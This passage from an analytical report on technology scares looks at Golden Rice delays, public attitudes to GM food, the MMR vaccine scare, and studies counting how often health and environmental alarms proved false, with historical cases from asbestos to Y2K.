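Wesseler and Zilberman's figure for deaths may be too high, although they consider their assumptions cautious because they left out effects such as stunted growth. A trial with about a million children in northern India, published in 2013, found a death rate only 4 percent lower among those given vitamin A capsules, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier trials elsewhere had found a reduction of nearly a quarter.

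The start date matters even more, and a start in 2002 was never realistic. The first Golden Rice contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and scientists published a version with about twenty times as much only in 2005. Breeders also had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. According to the Food Revolution Network, which is critical of GM food, seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in 2001, and the institute was running confined field trials by 2008.

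Keeping all the other assumptions and moving only the start date gives these totals:

| Year Indian farmers could have started | Life-years lost by waiting until 2012 |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,425,000 |
| 2005 | 953,000 |
| 2008 | 520,000 |
| 2010 | 253,000 |
| 2012 | 0 |

If the rice was ready only in 2012, opponents did India no harm during the decade the estimate covers. Each year they blocked it after that would have led to the loss of about 160,000 life-years.

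### Poor yields and reluctant farmers

Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, who studies rice farming, argue in *Disembedding grain* (2016) that breeding was the main obstacle. They say the trait was difficult to breed into varieties that grow well in the Philippines, where both have worked. In field trials between 2011 and 2013, Golden Rice yielded less than the ordinary varieties, and IRRI switched to a different version.

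In August 2013, protesters uprooted a trial plot of about 1,000 square metres in Camarines Sur province. Supporters of Golden Rice often mention this attack, but losing one plot could not have lowered the yields at the other sites.

Breeders in India had similar trouble. Bollinedi and colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2017 that they had crossed one of the improved versions into Swarna, a very widely grown Indian rice. The plants were stunted and pale and produced little grain. Neither Greenpeace nor the Indian government was responsible for this, because the fault was genetic: the added DNA had landed inside a gene that rice needs for normal growth.

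A productive variety might still not have reached the children who needed it. In *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory*, Glover, Kim and Stone (2020) challenge the assumption that the rice would reach them once released. They surveyed and interviewed more than 115 farmers in Nueva Ecija, a major rice-growing province, and found that farmers chose seed for how well it would grow and sell, not for its vitamins. Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* quotes Stone as saying that many families whose children lack vitamin A have no rice land. Families in the mountains won't plant it either, because breeders put the trait into lowland varieties.

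This is a good objection to forecasts of rapid uptake, but it weakens the Indian estimate less, because Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the rice would relieve only 9 percent of the burden. A government can also pay farmers to grow the rice and give it to poor families, so the rice doesn't have to compete for commercial growers.

### Whether the rules slowed the breeding

Supporters of Golden Rice reply that the breeding took so long because of regulation. Potrykus argued in *Nature* in 2010 that regulation had delayed the rice for years, and the science writer Ed Regis, in *Golden Rice* (2019), blames the delay more on regulation than on protests.

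Their argument depends on how regulators approve GM crops. Each time scientists insert genes into a plant, the DNA lands in a different place, and regulators assess each insertion, called an "event", separately. Because the safety tests are expensive, a public institute has to pick one event early and hope it works. A conventional breeder can grow hundreds of candidates in open fields and discard the bad ones. If Golden Rice breeders had been free to do the same, they would probably have noticed sooner that one event stunted the plants, and had others ready.

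The Philippines provides some evidence for this. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), the country's Supreme Court temporarily froze new applications for GM crops in December 2015, in a case that Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG had brought against an insect-resistant aubergine. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) applied for a field trial of Golden Rice in February 2017. The two groups objected, and PhilRice got its permit in May 2019, 27 months after applying. According to ISAAA, a Philippine official said in 2026 that a standard evaluation takes 35 to 40 working days.

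Stone and Glover call the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly". They point out that as late as 2017 IRRI said it still had to develop Golden Rice into suitable varieties, get approval from national regulators and show that the rice improved people's vitamin A levels in ordinary communities. They are right about 2002. But while IRRI's list shows that the rice was unfinished, it doesn't rule out regulation as part of the reason, because IRRI could hardly test the rice in ordinary communities without regulatory approval.

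### Approval and a court order in the Philippines

Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared Golden Rice in 2018, and PhilRice says the Philippines cleared it in December 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. By late 2022 farmers in a few provinces had started planting it.

They did so on a small scale. DA Ilocos, a regional office of the agriculture department, described an allocation of 120 kilograms of seed, enough for 3 hectares, to six growers in Pangasinan. The office was not yet producing the rice for sale and intended it for local governments in areas with many malnourished children.

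In October 2022 MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the Supreme Court to stop Golden Rice and the GM aubergine, and the court referred the case to the Court of Appeals. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permits for both crops (Pulta, 2024, *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*). It also blocked all new applications for GM crops until the government improved its risk assessments and monitoring. In August it narrowed the ban to the two crops.

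The judges relied on the precautionary principle, saying there was no "full scientific certainty" about the effects of either crop, good or bad. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2024) argues that they misread the principle, and quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, which applies it "where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage". Under that wording, someone must first identify a serious threat, and then uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The judges came close to treating uncertainty itself as the threat. By that standard, a court could ban almost any new crop, because science never provides full certainty.

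Their argument about monitoring was better. According to the Inquirer, they found that government agencies were doing no "genuine, exhaustive, independent, and active monitoring" of the crops. That would be a good reason to order the agencies to start monitoring, but it is a weak reason to stop a rice that four food regulators had cleared.

PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the court was still reviewing the case that December and that the ban remained in force. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions "Supreme Court rulings" on Golden Rice, but the phrase probably refers to the Court of Appeals decision. No Supreme Court judgment on the appeal has been reported, so the ban was probably still in force in late 2026.

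A July 2026 report seems to contradict this, but its summary names the wrong rice. The summary of ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) announces a successful pilot harvest of Golden Rice, while the headline correctly refers to a rice rich in zinc. The report is based on PhilRice's *Healthier rice posts high yield in Ilocos Norte*, which describes a farmer who harvested 8.14 tonnes per hectare of a variety called Zinc Rice 2, about twice the national average, and doesn't mention Golden Rice. ISAAA may have confused the registration numbers, Rc 648 for the zinc rice and Rc 682 for Golden Rice. The harvest is therefore no evidence that Golden Rice yields well or that anyone was growing it again.

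Philippine regulators are still open to GM rice. In April 2026 they approved another variety, with added iron and zinc, for commercial planting. MASIPAG wants that approval suspended too, and argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which seeds can't fix.

### How much of the loss to blame on opponents

If breeders had been able to treat Golden Rice like any other new variety, Indian farmers might have started growing it between 2008 and 2010. By Wesseler and Zilberman's method, the extra rules would then account for a loss of between 250,000 and 520,000 life-years. Opponents are responsible for only part of that loss, since governments would have regulated GM food to some extent without a campaign. If their share is half, which is only a guess, it comes to between 125,000 and 260,000 life-years, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the published 1.4 million. The true figure could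 be zero if the breeding problems would have lasted beyond 2012 anyway.

If Golden Rice had been finished, opponents would probably have tried to stop it in India, and they might well have succeeded, given that the government halted the GM aubergine in 2010. But even if they would have blocked it, their campaign did not cause deaths while the rice was still unfinished.

Opponents are much more clearly responsible for the delay in the Philippines after April 2024, because they asked for the court order and the permit would otherwise have stood. Wesseler and Zilberman cite an estimate that Golden Rice would bring the Philippines net benefits of $16 million to $88 million a year. At that rate, the order had cost between $40 million and $230 million by December 2026. The real loss is probably smaller, since hardly any farmers were growing the rice when the court stopped it. Stone and Glover also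 say the country had already halved vitamin A deficiency among children through conventional nutrition programmes.

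## What happened to public knowledge and acceptance

A controversy may do damage that outlasts any ban or court order by leaving people less knowledgeable about a technology or less willing to accept it. Knowledge and acceptance are separate, since a geneticist can refuse to eat GM food and someone who has never heard of a gene can be willing to eat it. People often treat them as one problem because they assume that anyone who rejects a technology scientists consider safe must not understand it, an assumption researchers call the deficit model.

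### Scientists and the public on GM food

In Pew Research Center's *5 key findings on what Americans and scientists think about science* (2015), 88 percent of scientists thought GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the American public. This was the widest gap among the 13 issues compared. The scientists were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science from every discipline, so most were not experts on food.

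Ignorance of science explains only some of this gap. In Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food* (2015), 48 percent of Americans who knew more about science called GM food safe and 47 percent called it unsafe. Among those who knew less, 26 percent called it safe and 66 percent unsafe. Two-thirds of the public, including a majority of people with postgraduate degrees, thought scientists had no clear understanding of the health effects. KQED's *Americans don't trust scientists' take on food issues* describes a survey in which only 14 percent knew that almost all scientists consider GM food safe. Years of public argument could easily explain why so few knew, but a single survey can't show that they do.

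Pew later asked a different question, whether GM food is worse for health than other food. The first two rounds are in Pew Research Center's *Public Perspectives on Food Risks*, and the third is in Funk (2020), *About half of U.S. adults are wary of health effects*.

| Americans who said GM food is worse for health | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39% | 49% | 51% |
| Low science knowledge | 29% | 52% | Not given |
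| High science knowledge | 37% | 38% | Not given |

In 2016 people who knew little science were less worried about GM foods than people who knew a lot, but in 2018 they were more worried. Low knowledge alone can't explain both results. Pew Research Center suggests that people with little information hold "soft" opinions that shift easily, but warns that the other questions in the two surveys differed, which may have affected the answers. An earlier Rutgers University survey fits the idea of soft opinions. Choi's *Americans unsure about GM foods* reports that support was falling because more people were unsure, not because more disapproved, and that mentioning possible benefits often raised approval substantially.

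Acceptance also fell while awareness rose. The share of Americans who had heard nothing about GM food dropped from 19 percent in 2016 to 12 percent in 2019, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 55 Final Topline* (2020). Of those who had heard a lot, 55 percent thought it unhealthy, compared with 39 percent of those who had heard nothing. This fits poorly with Grady and Castro's panic cycle, in which fear fades once the public has used a technology. Americans had been eating GM food for twenty years by 2016. But most of them could not tell when they were eating it, and a weedkiller-tolerant soya bean offers shoppers no obvious benefit, so familiarity had little chance to reassure them.

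Elsewhere many people have no firm view. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) covers 20 countries and territories. Across them, a median of 48 percent called GM food unsafe, 13 percent called it safe and 37 percent said they didn't know enough to judge. The American survey behind the 2015 report recorded far fewer undecided people, so the two surveys can't be compared to show a trend.

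### What the strongest opponents know

Fernbach and colleagues (2019) tested whether the people most opposed to GM food also know the least. They asked 501 American adults to rate their opposition to GM food and their concern about it from 1 to 7, and then how well they understood it. The participants then judged whether 15 statements about science were true, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". A confident right answer earned three points and a confident wrong one lost three, so scores could range from −45 to 45.

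On average, each extra point of opposition went with a test score 1.35 points lower and self-rated understanding 0.26 points higher. At those rates, the most extreme opponents would score about 8 points lower than people with no opposition and rate their own understanding about 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. The results held when the researchers controlled for education.

They found the same mismatch between confidence and knowledge in samples of 540 Americans, 500 French people and 519 Germans, although the fall in knowledge was not statistically significant in France and Germany. In a 2005 survey of 25 European countries, they found that stronger opposition went with significantly lower knowledge in 20, including France and Germany.

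Another 505 Americans answered the same questions about gene therapy, which alters genes inside a patient's body to treat disease. They were less opposed to it than people were to GM food, but the pattern was the same. Among 499 Americans asked about climate change, however, neither tested knowledge nor self-rated understanding was significantly related to rejecting the scientific consensus. Fernbach and colleagues think party loyalty outweighs knowledge on climate change, which, unlike GM food, divides liberals from conservatives.

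The differences between these averages are real but small. In the main American sample, opposition accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in test scores, and in the older French and German data for about 3 percent. Many firm opponents must therefore know more science than many supporters.

Opponents aren't the only people who are confident that they understand the science. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* describes a British survey in which people with strongly positive views of genetics were also surer than others that they understood it, though they, unlike the opponents, were right.

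One result hints that alarm might increase this confidence. Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers’ knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found that consumers who had seen more negative information about GM food tended to overestimate how much they knew. But those with more education and higher incomes also tended to do so, and people who already dislike GM food may seek out bad news about it.

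### Whether opponents would change their minds

If opposition rests on moral conviction, better information may make no difference. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed Americans in 2013 and classified 64 percent as opponents. Of these, 71 percent agreed that genetic engineering of plants and animals should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". These absolute opponents were more disgusted than others by stories of people eating GM tomatoes or apples. The researchers also ran a separate pilot study in which some participants read ten arguments for GM food before answering. Of those who read the arguments, 29 percent were absolute opponents, compared with 35 percent of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

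Scott and colleagues infer that many opponents are "evidence insensitive". This goes beyond their question, which asked people whether they would support a ban even if the risks were minor, not whether any evidence could change their minds. Someone convinced that GM food is poisonous may also not take the premise of minor risks seriously.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* tested this objection in five new studies and found that most supposed absolutists had misunderstood the question or could not answer it validly. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. Most opponents would welcome GM food in an imagined world where it was safe and useful. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) reanalysed the original data and concluded that perceived harm explained absolutists' moral judgements far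 better than disgust did.

The original team has not changed its position. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found that 81 percent of opponents in America, 87 percent in Germany and 93 percent in France wanted a ban whatever the consequences. These opponents were also less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it, so their answers do reflect something stronger than ordinary doubt. But a larger sample doesn't resolve how people understood the question. Most opponents probably do care about consequences, and believe the consequences are bad.

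### Lessons and labels

The surveys so far show which attitudes go together. McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues ran an experiment with 231 American undergraduates to test whether knowledge changes attitudes (*Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, 2019). For three weeks, half of the students took short online lessons on genes, DNA and how scientists modify crops, while the other half took similar lessons on nutrition. The GM lessons avoided saying whether the food was safe, because earlier attempts to persuade people of its safety had left opinion more polarised.

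| Average score | GM lessons, before | GM lessons, after | Nutrition lessons, before | Nutrition lessons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to GM food | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Perceived risk | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| GM questions right, out of 14 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The students who learned about GM science came to like GM food more and fear it less. By the end, according to the University of Rochester, 40 percent of them had a positive attitude, compared with 30 percent of the control group. Because the lessons were assigned at random, they very probably caused the change.

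The change was modest, though. The students still got fewer than half of the questions right, and a test of their automatic associations with GM and organic food showed no shift. The main analysis included only 160 students, and nobody checked whether their new attitudes lasted. Undergraduates who sign up for extra credit may also be more open to a lesson than committed campaigners. In the same researchers' surveys, a general preference for natural food predicted attitudes much more strongly than knowledge of GM technology did.

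Vermont tried something simpler in July 2016, when it became the only American state to make companies label GM food. Many scientists and food companies had feared that shoppers would read the label as a warning. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared the change in opposition there with the change in the country as a whole:

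effect of labels = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (nation after − nation before)

Labelling reduced opposition to GM food by an estimated 19 percent. Alliance for Science's *Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (2018) reports that, in data from more than 7,800 consumers between 2014 and 2017, opposition rose nationally but fell in Vermont. People may feel less threatened by an ingredient when they can see which foods contain it and avoid them if they like.

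One weakness of the comparison is that the Vermont survey asked how far people supported or opposed GM food, while the national one asked how concerned they were, as Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) explains. Someone can be worried about a food without opposing it, so one measure could change without the other. A federal law also overrode Vermont's within weeks. But several large food companies had begun labelling their products across the country to comply with Vermont's law. If labels reassure people, they would have reassured some of the comparison group too, making the estimate too low.

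The two studies suggest that opposition can soften while the dispute over safety remains unresolved, though neither measured the effects of a scare. Shoppers learned nothing about genetics from Vermont's labels, so acceptance can evidently rise without much gain in knowledge.

### Worry and knowledge in Europe

Europe has longer records from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Among Britons with an opinion, support for GM food fell from about two-thirds in 1996 to under half in 1999, the period of the BSE crisis and the row over Pusztai's potatoes. Across the EU, the share of people who said they worried about GM organisms in food rose from 62 percent in 2005 to 66 percent in 2010.

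In 2019, only 27 percent named GM ingredients as a concern. Most of that drop is probably due to a change in method, since interviewers now asked people to choose from a list of topics instead of rating each one. But worry about GM food also seems to have faded somewhat compared with other worries about food, roughly twenty years after it took off. In 2010, pesticide residues worried 72 percent of Europeans, only slightly more than GM food did. In 2019, 39 percent chose pesticide residues, well above the figure for GM ingredients.

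The Eurobarometer also repeated some questions about biology, which gives a rare view of knowledge during the controversy. One statement was that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. About 35 percent of Europeans knew that this was false in 1996, the same share knew it in 1999, and 41 percent did in 2005. (*The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* cites a survey in which 57 percent of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes have genes.)

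Another statement was that eating GM fruit could change a person's own genes. The share of Europeans who knew this was false fell from 48 percent in 1996 to 42 percent in 1999, at the height of the alarm, and then rose to 54 percent by 2005. The alarm may have spread this mistake for a few years. It did not leave Europeans knowing less about genes in the long run, although they might have learned faster without it.

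### The MMR vaccine after 1998

Vaccination registers measure acceptance by what people do rather than what they tell pollsters. The best-documented fall in acceptance after a health scare was for MMR, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and twelve colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* describing twelve children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. Some parents had linked the symptoms to MMR. The team had no comparison group and wrote that it had not proved a link, but Wakefield told a press conference that he favoured giving the three vaccines separately.

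News coverage peaked four years later, in 2002, when reporters wanted to know whether Tony Blair's baby son had been given the vaccine. The science writer Ben Goldacre puts the number of British stories about MMR that year at 1,257. In November, Madsen and colleagues published a study of more than half a million Danish children that found autism was no more common among those who had received MMR than among those who had not.

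| Year ending in March | Two-year-olds in England who had received MMR |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 92% |
| 1998 | 91% |
| 2000 | 88% |
| 2002 | 84% |
| 2004 | 80% |
| 2008 | 85% |
| 2013 | 92% |

When uptake was lowest, nearly 70,000 more children a year reached the age of two without MMR than would have at the 1996 rate. Some of them had it later or had single vaccines privately.

A comparison within Wales gives stronger evidence that news coverage reduced vaccination. In 1997, before Wakefield's paper appeared, the *South Wales Evening Post* began campaigning for parents who thought the MMR vaccine had harmed their children. Mason and Donnelly (2000) found that uptake then fell by 13.6 percent where the newspaper circulated, but by only 2.4 percent in the rest of Wales. Families across Wales had the same health service and saw the same national news, so the newspaper probably caused much of the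 difference.

Measles took longer to return. England and Wales had 56 confirmed cases in 1998, more than 1,300 in 2008 and about 2,000 in 2012. Between November 2012 and July 2013, an outbreak centred on Swansea, the *Evening Post*'s home city, led to about 1,200 reported cases and one death. Many of the patients were aged 10 to 18 and had been due for MMR during the scare. *The Lancet* had retracted the paper in 2010 and uptake among toddlers was nearly back to normal, but that did not protect teenagers who had missed their injections years before.

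The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism lowered acceptance of the vaccine, though it was a false alarm because none of the large studies found the feared harm. When Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers surveyed the British public in 2002, 53 percent thought the evidence for and against a link was equally strong, and only 23 percent knew that most of it favoured the vaccine. This was apparently because journalists had given both sides equal space, so even a parent who followed the news closely could have been misinformed.

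Better-educated parents turned away from MMR faster than other parents, the reverse of what the deficit model would have predicted. Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2011) found that they were more likely than other parents to have their children vaccinated before the controversy, and became less likely during it. They seem to have picked up the latest health news sooner, as educated people usually do, but this time the news was wrong.

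### Which came first

Nearly all the evidence on public knowledge of GM food comes from surveys that question people only once. Such surveys can't show that alarm lowered scientific literacy, because the low knowledge may have come first. People who know little biology may be easier to frighten. Alarm could also put people off learning more, since those who feel sure they understand a subject have little reason to read about it. Distrust of scientists might also cause both the opposition to GM food and the lack of interest in science. Any of these could explain the pattern that Fernbach and colleagues found.

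The Eurobarometer repeated questions across surveys, but interviewers spoke to different people each time, and the EU gained ten members between 1999 and 2005. Although the results can show that average knowledge did not collapse, they can't show whether the most alarmed people learned less than others.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow the same people from before a scare until several years after it, in places where the press covered it heavily and places where it did not. They would need to test what people know about the technology, ask what they think scientists believe, and record what they buy or refuse. Mason and Donnelly compared vaccination between these two kinds of places but did not test what people knew. Gene-edited food offers another chance, because farmers and shops in England can sell it under the new rules well before those in the EU can. The first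 interviews would have to take place before most shoppers have heard of it.

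## How often alarms about technology have been false

People who have lived through a few false alarms, such as the MMR scare, may reasonably expect the next alarm to be false too. CSIS goes furthest, claiming that every earlier panic proved wrong. Hardly anyone has checked this by counting how many alarms were false. Hansen and Tickner made the largest count in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 alarms that somebody had called false and agreed that only four were.

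### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the agency published a volume of case studies about warnings that governments ignored. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but none proved suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) did its own search for examples, and the 2013 chapter sets out the results case by case.

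The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they turned first to reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national reviews, and then to journal articles.

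| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The evidence points to actual harm | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators never acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic dismissed one harm and overlooked others | Hair dye and cancer |
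| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Removing the risk could create another | Nitrites, which may form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was not there | Saccharin |

Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American law required a warning label, but the mechanism turned out not to apply to people. American regulators stopped approving new uses of food irradiation for nearly twenty years, although irradiated food is safe to eat. Two other alarms were not about technologies. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest again, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

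The swine flu case did the most harm. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, from a strain resembling the flu that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, but officials feared they could not distribute it fast enough. About 40 million Americans had the injection. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them then developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million other people, and officials suspended the programme. The flu never came back. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible on what scientists knew at the time. Their defence fits the decision to make the vaccine better than the decision to inject everyone, since British researchers had by then given the virus to six volunteers and seen only minor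 symptoms.

### Why four in 88 is not the base rate

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced", but their count cannot support that because their cases are not a representative sample of alarms. Most came from four books, and several of the authors were critics of regulation looking for scares to debunk. The list therefore omits warnings that nobody disputes, such as the one about thalidomide, and fears about bicycles and jazz, which no critic of environmental rules had reason to mention. It is a good test of the critics, who did badly, since nearly a third of their supposed false alarms concerned real hazards.

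The requirement that regulators had acted matters just as much. MMR counts as an unregulated alarm because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so one of the most damaging false alarms of recent decades is not among the four. Whether regulators act can also be a matter of chance. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, looked at 15 European laws and rulings and found no consistent standard for how much evidence justified precaution. (They also misreport the earlier count, saying that all but four of the 88 alarms were real or undecided. Another 24 were neither.)

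Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and his colleagues classed risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value. He argues that with criteria like these, even a risk that does not exist can be classed as real. Some of their classifications support this criticism. For example, they list monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the American food regulator considers the flavouring safe. They also made errors in the other direction, such as listing BSE as undecided although the human form of the disease had killed more than 170 people in Britain.

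Hansen and Tickner do not classify nuclear power or GM organisms as false alarms, although these are the two technologies that critics of AI warnings cite most often. They treat GM organisms as undecided. They put nuclear power under "too narrow a definition of risk", because complaints about exaggerated fear of accidents leave out cost and radioactive waste, and they add that the halt in American construction was never an official ban. They are right that economics did much to stop construction. But the fact that reactors are expensive does not make a fear of accidents more accurate, and under their rules a fear that stopped reactors without a formal ban could never count as a false positive.

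Some of the verdicts have also changed over time. The National Academies' 2016 review made the alarm about the GM crops then on sale look more likely to be false, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization did the same for the alarm about mobile phones and brain cancer. The alarm about bisphenol A, once common in babies' bottles, now looks more justified, and the EU decided in 2024 to ban the chemical from food containers.

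The share of alarms that were false depends heavily on the undecided cases. Excluding the 13 cases about trade-offs and narrow definitions leaves 75 for a rough calculation. Counting only the four official false alarms gives a share of 5 percent. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false too raises it to 20 percent, which is slightly too high because one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure many women. If half of the undecided alarms were also false, the share is 41 percent, and if all of them were, it is 63 percent.

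### Thirty-one warnings from 1948 to 1971

In his 2004 book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 public controversies over health that Edward Lawless had written about in 1977. Mazur chose old cases because the science had had time to settle. According to a review of the book in *Resources*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 percent) mistaken.

Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished valid warnings from false ones. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group, and more often when the news was not already full of other health scares. Warnings that were hyped or heavily covered in the press were just as likely to be true as the rest. This is a problem for the view of Goode, and of Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors, that heated language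 is a sign of panic. The useful signs also have exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT and who was working as a writer, not in a laboratory.

With only 31 cases, the true share of false alarms could lie anywhere between about 25 and 60 percent, even if the cases were a random sample. They were not random, because Lawless's team picked them from more than 200 episodes without firm criteria, and all of them had made the news. A review in *Choice*, quoted by the publisher of Mazur's book, notes that nobody has made a comparable study of warnings that were ignored, got little publicity and later proved true. The two counts also differ on individual cases. For example, Mazur counts the American government's 1959 warning about cranberries contaminated with a weedkiller as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider it undecided.

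Both counts contradict CSIS's claim that all past panics proved wrong. Most of them may have, but neither count shows this.

### Asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide

Collections of ignored warnings include hazards that a count of press scares can miss. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the writers of the 2001 volume had to say when the first credible scientific warning of each hazard came and what the authorities did about it. For asbestos in Britain, the warning came in 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers. In 1930 a government study found that about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined had scarred lungs. Rules on dust followed in 1931, but they covered only some factories. By 1960 doctors had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain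 did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and about 5,000 people a year there still die from past exposure. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma alone in the hundreds of thousands.

People heard warnings about leaded petrol in the 1920s. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died, some of them delirious, after exposure to the lead compound that oil companies were adding to petrol to stop engines knocking. At a government conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead from exhausts would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anybody noticed. A committee then studied 252 garage workers and drivers for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and asked for more research. The industry paid for most of that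 research for the next four decades. In 1979 Herbert Needleman linked lead in children's teeth to lower IQ scores. He and David Gee later recounted the history of leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by between two and three points. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

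Thalidomide is a mixed case because the early concerns about its safety were not about birth defects. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Doctors were reporting nerve damage by 1960, but the drug stayed on sale. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to babies born with shortened or missing limbs, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within days. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it, at first because of gaps in the safety data and later because of the reports of nerve damage. She spared thousands of families from a harm that nobody had identified when she first refused.

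### The ozone layer, and alarms that work

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were rising into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would split off chlorine, and each chlorine atom could destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase the gases down. Countries were already acting on a prediction when they adopted the Vienna Convention, which prepared the way for Montreal, two months before the hole was reported. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) nevertheless lists the convention among the results of the hole's discovery.

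Slides from CHE (2013), an American environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. These figures come from models of what would have happened without that action. Hansen and Tickner's list also includes the ozone warning, because a 1994 book dismissed it as a false alarm seven years after governments acted on it.

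When people heed a warning in time, little harm follows and the warning looks false. The predicted famine that CSIS mentions may partly be an example, since fear of hunger helped plant breeders get money for the high-yielding wheat and rice that fed Asia. But anyone can defend a failed prediction this way, so the defence needs evidence that the danger was real and that the response removed it. Measurements of chlorine and ozone provided that evidence for CFCs.

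### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could misread 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that this Y2K bug would make power grids, banks and aircraft fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments spent about $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong. According to edie, the European Environment Agency considered the bug a possible false positive to examine later.

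The Y2K bug was real. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield missed it in one program, which then miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and staff wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It is harder to say whether the repairs were worth the money. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was wasted, because countries and small firms that had prepared very little also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that these latecomers relied on software that its makers had already fixed. That explains some of their success, but probably not all of it. The engineers were right to warn about the bug, but the predictions of social collapse were far too strong. A cheaper programme that concentrated on critical systems and repaired the rest as they failed might have done nearly as well.

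### Asilomar

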